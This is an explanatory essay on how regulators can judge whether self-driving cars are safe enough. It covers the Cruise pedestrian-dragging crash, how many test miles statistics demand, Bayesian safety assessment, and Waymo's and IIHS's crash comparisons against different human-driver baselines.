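However, the commission requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It was writing about how cars behave in a crash, but the same reasoning applies to permits. Permitting cars with a positive risk balance doesn't violate the ban if they make everyone safer, but it does in the region with 70 deaths, where people who never ride face a higher risk so that others can face a lower one. The commission also says that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

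Taken literally, "in equal measure" would also rule out a car that halves passenger deaths but cuts pedestrian deaths by only a tenth, even though nobody is worse off. That seems too strict, and vaccination does not protect everyone equally either. A more sensible reading is that nobody's risk is allowed to rise.

### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash shows how these conditions can matter in practice. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal. While she crossed the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane, where a human driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and then fled.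 The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. Immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi reacted late and hit her about 0.8 seconds later at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel ran over her, and the robotaxi stopped.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. It drove off at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath, although a camera on its left side showed her legs. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet instead of 20. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started moving again.

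By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to findings Cruise later published. That day, Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October.

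The law firm that investigated for Cruise found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It had agreed to pay another $1.5 million two months earlier under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

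On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless cars to the public and to test them without a driver, but let the company keep testing with a safety driver. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, later fined Cruise that amount and kept its passenger permit suspended.

Nobody had shown that Cruise breached the comparative standard. One crash is weak evidence about a failure rate, and Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet running by calling the crash extremely rare and pointing to the company's overall record. California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe performance, misrepresented safety information and an unreasonable risk to the public, but gives no crash rate or numerical limit.

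The dragging clearly failed the test of unreasonable risk. Cruise's own engineering consultants accepted that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman's 2024 talk, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the crash as negligent driving and statistical arguments as irrelevant to it. It is less clear whether the first impact failed the test, because the consultants judged that a reasonable human could not have reacted in time, although a computer could have. Koopman complains that they kept changing the comparison, sometimes holding the car to a human standard and sometimes excusing it as immature technology.

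Regulators need companies' reports to calculate a failure rate. Cruise did not make its cars more dangerous by leaving out that one had dragged a pedestrian, but if regulators cannot trust companies' reports, they cannot tell whether a car meets either standard.

### One fault in every car

Self-driving cars that run the same software can all have the same flaw, which makes one car's failure more worrying than one human driver's. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported, because any of them might have done the same thing as the car in the crash. Cruise's defenders could still fairly point out that a human started the crash and fled, yet nobody suggested banning human drivers.

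Koopman and Widen warn that such shared faults could injure many people at once. A company might send out a defective update, or a power cut might switch off a city's traffic lights and disrupt hundreds of cars. Hackers could exploit the same weakness across a fleet. A forecast that treats crashes as independent events does not account for these risks.

An average can hide the danger. Suppose that human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, in unrelated crashes. An automated fleet would normally kill 50, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that kills 2,000 people before engineers can withdraw it. The expected yearly toll is:

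50 + (0.01 × 2,000) = 70

The fleet is still 30% safer than people on average. If the chance of a faulty update is 3% a year, expected deaths rise to 110 a year, and the fleet is more dangerous than people. Even then, there is a 74% chance (0.97 to the power of 10) that ten years will pass without one. Regulators would then see about 50 deaths a year for a decade and conclude that the cars were twice as safe as people.

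Shared software also has an advantage, since engineers can correct a fault in every car within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. Companies can also limit the danger by sending each update to 1% of the fleet first. If they notice the fault there, it kills about 20 people instead of 2,000, and a 3% yearly chance of such a fault adds only 0.6 expected deaths a year. Staged updates would not help with a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once.

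Human driving offers no useful baseline for a fault that makes many self-driving cars crash at once, because millions of people do not make the same fatal mistake on the same day. A regulator could instead set an absolute limit on this risk, as aviation authorities do for equipment failures that could destroy an aircraft. The rule might cap the yearly chance that a single fault kills more than 100 people, however safe the fleet is on average.

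## How much testing would show that a system meets either standard?

The most direct way to find out whether cars meet whichever limit a regulator chooses is to drive them and count the deaths, but fatal crashes are so rare that this takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance each year would cause about one death every four years. A fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers would still have about an even chance of going a year without a death.

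### Driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock begin with the easiest case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test. Let F be the chance that a car kills someone in any given mile, and let R = 1 − F be the chance that it does not. If the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. The confidence level C is one minus that chance:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for the distance gives:

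n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years. A fleet whose true rate was 1.09 would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the distance needed at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the rate. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the fleet needs 423 million miles. At 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it becomes 0.7, and 64 million miles are enough. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the distances at 95% confidence are 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

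The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will probably kill someone eventually. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death. One 80% safer would have a 55% chance, so it would fail this test almost half the time.

A regulator can allow for some deaths by requiring more miles. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the exact rule, which uses the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events. Let m be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause on average over the test distance. A fleet passes with k deaths if:

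e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) ≤ 0.05

The left side is the chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do this well by luck. With no deaths, m must be 3.00, which corresponds to the same 275 million miles as before. With one death, m must be 4.74, or 435 million miles, and with two it must be 6.30, or 578 million miles.

The company has to choose k, the number of deaths the test allows, before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no deaths, has one, extends the test to 435 million miles, has a second and extends it again to 578 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then have a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stops, instead of 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data, but Betschinske and colleagues found that they rarely reduce the minimum distance.

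### Measuring the rate

A clean record puts a ceiling on the death rate without revealing what the rate is. To estimate the rate itself, the fleet has to have a good many deaths. If it has x deaths, the 95% confidence interval is roughly x ± 1.96√x, so the margin of error as a fraction of x is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20%:

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths. The test fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Measuring the injury rate as precisely as the death rate would take 125 million miles, and measuring the crash rate that precisely would take 51 million.

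### Proving an improvement

The comparative standard does not require a precise estimate. It only requires evidence that the fleet's rate is below the human rate H. In Kalra and Paddock's test, the fleet passes if its upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data, is below H:

(x + 1.645√x) ÷ n < H

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters here. If the cars are safer than people by a fraction A, they will cause n × (1 − A) × H deaths on average. Putting that number in place of x and solving for n gives:

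n = (1 − A) ÷ A² × 1.645² ÷ H

Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles of testing. Over that distance, the automated cars would kill about 43 people, and human drivers about 54.

However, the calculation assumes that the cars cause exactly the average number of deaths. About half the time they will cause more, and the fleet will fail the test even though it is 20% safer. The test's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real improvement, is therefore 50%. To raise it to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the test fleet. The same test takes 161 million miles if it counts injuries instead of deaths, and 65 million if it counts crashes.

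The A² in the formula makes small improvements very hard to prove. Halving the improvement halves the gap between the two death tolls but leaves the random variation about the same. The gap grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the variation grows only with its square root, so the fleet has to drive about four times as far to compensate. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

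The next table compares the formula with exact Poisson calculations, at 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

| True improvement | Miles by the formula | Miles by the exact method | Deaths allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 51 billion | 54 billion | about 550 |
| 20% | 11 billion | 13 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
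| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The formula works fairly well for small improvements but badly for large ones. It gives 177 million miles for an 80% improvement, which cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 14% chance of driving 177 million miles without killing anyone, and 95% confidence requires that chance to be no more than 5%.

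The error comes from the normal approximation, which treats the number of deaths as if it followed a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock recommend it only when the expected number is above 30. Over 177 million miles, a fleet that was 80% safer than people would cause 0.4 deaths on average, and a bell curve centred on 0.4 assigns a lot of probability to negative numbers of deaths. If there are no deaths, the formula's upper bound is zero, however few miles the cars have driven.

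The exact method gives a more useful test, which a fleet passes if it causes two or fewer deaths over 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have at most a 4.9% chance of passing. A fleet that was 80% safer would cause 1.26 deaths on average and have an 87% chance of passing.

Kalra and Groves's 10% policy allows self-driving cars onto the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. A regulator would need 54 billion miles of driving to confirm from deaths alone that such cars were safer than people at all. Regulators can realistically confirm only a large improvement this way, which is an argument for requiring one or for accepting other kinds of evidence.

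All these distances are also based on a fixed, known human rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate is only an estimate. It also changes over time, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 for 2022. Allowing for this uncertainty would make every test longer.

A common objection is that a company could test with more than 100 cars. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one critic calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before it has permission for mass operation. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, compares this to certifying a new type of airliner before it has carried passengers. A commercial robotaxi fleet can reach 580 million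 miles in a few years, but by then the public has already borne the risk.

### One failure in a billion hours

The same formulas work for an absolute standard if the fixed limit L replaces H. The amount of testing needed depends on how far the system's true rate lies below the limit. The improved taxis from the first example, which kill 0.4 people per 100 million miles, would need about 1.2 billion miles to show that they beat human drivers who kill 1. They would need about 28 billion miles to show that they meet the state's limit of 0.5, because 0.4 is so close to it.

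Limits as strict as aviation's are far harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines for 34 years. For cars averaging 30 miles per hour, the same limit would require about 90 billion miles without a death.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether software engineers could avoid such tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running together would take 114,000 years on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli then looked at two possible shortcuts.

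The first was to extrapolate from debugging, in which engineers fix each fault they find and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. For one, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target and that the last would take 340,000 years to find. Across all six, estimates for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These times are so long because the rarest faults, which matter most for a target this strict, take the longest to appear.

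The second shortcut was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers could check for shared failures directly, but this takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a computer receives one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes little more than a year. A car's software handles many inputs every second, so the exception does not apply.

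Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. A good record with earlier products is not enough either. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer had no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12, which is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours.

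Neither paper shows that software cannot be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a few complex products have proved extremely reliable over years of use by many customers, but argue that nobody could have known this in advance.

Regulators have dealt with the problem in two ways. Aviation authorities left software out of the numerical limit and judged it by how carefully the company had developed it. British nuclear inspectors told plant designers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safeguards. A test of 30,000 demands without a failure would be enough to show that software meets that limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against giving up on numbers altogether. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful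 cases, and that a company that only follows a development standard may miss affordable ways to reduce risk.

### Shorter tests and what they assume

A regulator can reduce the miles required by using a *non-inferiority test*, which Kalra and Paddock mention as an option. The company then only has to show that its cars are not worse than people by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10%, a fleet that is 20% safer than people needs about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But the regulator might then permit cars that are up to 10% more dangerous than people. If cars that dangerous did a tenth of American driving, they would cause about 370 extra deaths a year. The test also saves few miles for very safe cars, since a fleet that is 80% safer would still need about 525 million miles.

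Counting more frequent events reduces the required driving much more. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a 2016 discussion among safety engineers, Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal, will still protect people when a computer drives. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a test based on crashes needs about 174 times fewer miles. A company could show that its cars crash half as often as human drivers in about 10 million miles, while showing the same reduction in deaths would take 1.8 billion.

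The saving depends on automated crashes being no deadlier than human ones. If a fleet crashes half as often but each crash is three times as likely to kill, it will pass the test and cause 50% more deaths. This could happen if the software avoids minor bumps well but sometimes fails to brake at high speed. Testers can establish how deadly the crashes are only by counting deaths, but serious injuries are more common and so give an earlier warning. Martyn Thomas added in the same discussion that the cars would have to face the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and just as often.

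Near misses are even more common. Some researchers measure how close cars come to colliding and use the statistics of extreme values to estimate how often they will collide. Betschinske and colleagues report that such estimates have matched real crash statistics with far less driving, but that they depend heavily on how researchers measure closeness.

Simulation seems to remove the limit on miles entirely. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, against 20 million on real roads. One way to turn simulations into a failure rate is to list the situations a car will meet, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by how often the software fails in it:

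R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … 

Here f is the frequency of a situation and p is the chance of a death when it occurs. The sum leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. If one such situation arises once every 10 million miles and causes a death one time in 20, it adds 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly half the human rate.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, add that developers have no sound rule for when to stop testing scenarios and no rigorous way to turn a simulator's inaccuracies into a measure of risk. Finding many faults does not necessarily make the car much safer, because some would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. In work funded by the car-parts maker Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the main ways to shorten road tests and concluded that none could fully replace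 driving.

### Starting with some confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculations leave out what engineers know about a car before it drives. *Conservative Bayesian inference* tries to use that knowledge without exaggerating it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask an assessor to state only a few beliefs. The most important is the probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal, ε. Many more detailed sets of beliefs are consistent with these few, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test, so that hidden optimism doesn't affect the result.

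For 95% confidence that the death rate is below p, after a test without deaths, the distance works out at:

n = [ln(19) + ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

Suppose that a car is either 100 times safer than human drivers or only as safe as they are. To be 95% sure that it is the safer kind, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.05). An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs only 69 million miles without a death to reach those odds, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. One who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

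If θ is 95%, no road testing is needed, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was supposed to provide. The method therefore replaces much of the road testing with the evidence behind θ, such as checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The shorter test is reasonable if that evidence is good, but it will be too short if θ reflects only a company's optimism about its own engineering.

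A death also weakens a claim far more if the assessor started with high confidence. For an assessor who is 90% sure, a death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary Poisson test requires 435 million after one death. The method uses the most cautious beliefs compatible with the assessor's answers, which assign the 90% to the car being almost perfect. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not almost perfect.

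The assessment also depends on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by braking when it should not or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still be dangerously overconfident.

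### When the software or the roads change

All these methods assume that future driving will resemble the driving in the test. Suppose that a car kills 0.2 people per 100 million miles on dry roads and 4 in snow. If 1% of its test miles are in snow, its overall rate is 0.24. If the company then deploys the same car in a colder region, where 10% of miles are in snow, its rate there will be 0.58. A larger test in the first region would have measured that region's rate more precisely, but the rate still would not apply to the colder region.

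The calculations also assume that the software stays the same, but companies update it all the time. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong. He defends the calculations as a best case, because a claim that fails even when all the old evidence counts will also fail when some of that evidence doesn't count.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much earlier testing still counts after a change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and the company updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply if the company keeps the software and moves the car to a new city.

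A company could avoid the problem by freezing its software until the test is over. But a test of 580 million miles can last for years, and meanwhile the cars would keep any dangerous fault that the engineers had found and knew how to fix.

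## Which human drivers should be the baseline, and what does the driving record show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough for regulators to compare their record with that of people. Almost 90% of those miles were in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Whether the record meets a comparative standard depends partly on which human drivers a regulator compares it with.

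### Four kinds of human driver

The usual baseline is everyone who drives in the same area, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo uses this baseline for its published results because it measures the cars' effect on the "status quo". It is the right baseline for counting the lives that the cars save if they replace typical driving, but it overstates the number if they mostly take customers from sober taxi drivers.

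A stricter baseline leaves out impaired and inattentive driving. Waymo's version, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), describes a sober driver who is always looking at the hazard. If such drivers crashed 40% less often than average, a car that crashed 20% less often than average would still crash a third more often than they do (0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33). Waymo uses NIEON to judge how well its software avoids collisions, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes one way to estimate that rate. The researcher Noah Goodall used studies that had recorded ordinary people's driving to work out how much their odds of a crash differed from those of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious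 driver, then adjusted the overall crash rate to match.

Drivers of new cars are a third possible baseline. Using them addresses Koopman and Widen's complaint that companies compare new robotaxis with old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

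The last candidate is the professional driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) applies this baseline to a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school. A Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman prefers to compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver, which is roughly what people expect a bus driver to be. Such a driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, because it was drop-off time and there were double-parked cars and a crossing guard.

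The essay is sympathetic to Koopman's view but identifies problems with his standard. Nobody has written down how cautious a professional must be on each kind of street, so after any crash a critic can say that the car should have been going slower. Companies might respond by avoiding busy streets. The essay therefore proposes explicit rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones, and a promise from regulators not to automatically blame the car for bad outcomes elsewhere. But an explicit rule can fail to cover the case that prompted it. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the Santa Monica crash happened 40 feet outside a school zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour, on a stretch where the limit was 25.

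It is also unclear whether professional drivers crash less than others. Waymo knows of no public data on crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. One study of mostly ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found 64.9 crashes per million miles, several times the 10.5 to 17.9 that Waymo's researchers estimated for the city's drivers as a whole. The two figures may not include the same minor collisions, and ride-hailing drivers may spend more time on dangerous streets. Still, a regulator who chose professional drivers as the baseline might set a more lenient standard than intended.

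### Making the comparison fair

Whichever drivers the regulator chooses, the raw numbers need several corrections. One is to count the vehicles that crash rather than the crashes. A robotaxi company reports a crash every time one of its cars is in one, so the human figure has to be counted the same way. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, found that the 6.1 million crashes American police recorded in 2021 involved 10.8 million vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the number of crashes therefore makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

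Kalra and Paddock used the number of people killed per mile, which was 1.37 per 100 million miles in 2021. They should have used the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, which was 1.96. At that rate, a fleet has to drive about 153 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 275 million.

Location matters even more. In the same benchmarks, drivers on San Francisco's surface streets had about three times as many injury crashes per mile as drivers on surface streets nationally. When Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the public, its cars moved to busier areas, where human drivers crash over 30% more often than in the county as a whole. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. It leaves freeways, which are safer per mile, out of the comparison because most of its driving has been on surface streets.

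Its benchmark does not yet adjust for the time of day, which could matter a great deal for deaths. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that driving on weekend nights was 6.2 times as risky as driving on weekdays in daylight. If robotaxis drive more at night than other cars do, the current benchmark is unfair to them.

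Finally, people do not report every crash. The federal government estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo has to report both kinds, and its cars' sensors detect even small bumps. In its comparisons, Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, but it does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

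### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data so that other researchers can check its results. The table compares Waymo's crashes through June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
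| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The last three rows are evidence against the worry about risk transfer. In these cities, the cars have also made driving less dangerous for people outside them.

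Waymo had only three serious crashes, but the gap is too big to be luck. The upper 95% confidence bound is about 7.8 crashes, still 87% below the human figure. Waymo would therefore beat any human baseline up to 87% safer than the average driver. Perhaps a sober professional in a new car is that safe, but nobody has shown it. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Waymo's serious crashes, though it would decide the outcome for a car only 20% safer than average.

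The count of three may be too low, however. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report describes someone as killed or incapacitated, and it marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo's figures through December 2025 already implied three serious crashes, against 38 for human drivers. Its cars then drove another 100 million miles without adding one, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. That may be what happened, or some police reports may still be missing. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) identifies four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 that federal data label as serious with hospitalisation. Adding all four to Waymo's three would give seven, still 88% below the human figure.

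The injury row depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

Robotaxis are often empty, which also complicates the comparison because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of human crashes and found no passenger aboard in 52% of the driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. When Jang left out the empty cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as crashes with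 injuries.

Empty miles do not take anyone anywhere, however, so the crash rate per mile with a passenger also matters. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it had three serious crashes in about 136 million miles with a passenger, still roughly 90% below the human rate per mile.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They excluded most of the rest as too minor, such as cases where someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes, 68% fewer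 per mile than human drivers in the same places.

This is less than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%.

The IIHS and Waymo figures differ most for San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. In Austin it found 4% more, but from a small sample. Waymo's own figures show its biggest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction IIHS found. There is good reason to think so, because California requires police forces to send the state their reports on injury crashes but not on crashes that only damage property, and some forces send few or none of the latter.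 Scanlon and colleagues found that only 33% of San Francisco's recorded crashes were damage-only, against 72% in the Phoenix area.

If the true share in San Francisco is also 72%, the city's drivers have about 2.4 times as many reportable crashes as the state's records show, and IIHS's 35% reduction would become about 73%, in line with Phoenix and Los Angeles. But the missing crashes may not explain everything, because San Francisco is dense and full of pedestrians, and a larger share of its crashes may really injure someone. Scanlon and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Waymo's injury figures are the better guide to the city because they largely avoid the problem.

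The IIHS study is independent in that its researchers chose which crashes to count, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Eric Teoh, who led the study, had also worked with Waymo employees on the main guidelines for such comparisons, the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). Agreement between the IIHS results and Waymo's own is good evidence that Waymo's calculations are correct, but it would not reveal an error in the data that both used.

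In the United States, outside researchers can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but could not say whether either number was high or low. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Chinese services are even harder to assess because the government publishes no crash data, although Apollo Go, the largest by reported mileage, had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026.

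Without mileage data, Jang's study cannot measure how often automated cars crash, so it compares the kinds of crashes they have with those of human drivers. In rear-end crashes severe enough to compare, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit from behind. Automated cars hit the car in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Without Waymo the figure was 14, but there were so few crashes that the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 45. A regulator therefore cannot assume that other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

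### Who caused the crashes?

Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. In another 12, someone crashed into a moving Waymo. In two, the Waymo was not hit, and in the last four, the blame was mixed or unclear.

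Waymo's figures do not support Koopman and Widen's fear that the cars brake too suddenly, despite the many rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, and human drivers would have had 169. In about half of those 169, or 85, the human driver would have been in front. IIHS found that Waymos run into the car ahead 91% less often than people do, which would account for about 8 of Waymo's 88 crashes and leave 80 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo. Other drivers therefore seem to hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit each other, and the large improvement comes from Waymos rarely hitting the car ahead.

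When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they usually stopped somewhere dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not allowed to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle hit the Waymo, so the crash does not appear in Waymo's comparison. Leaving such crashes out is reasonable because police records do not list vehicles that nobody hit, so the human figure omits them too. But if robotaxis cause this kind of crash more often than people do, the comparison will not show it.

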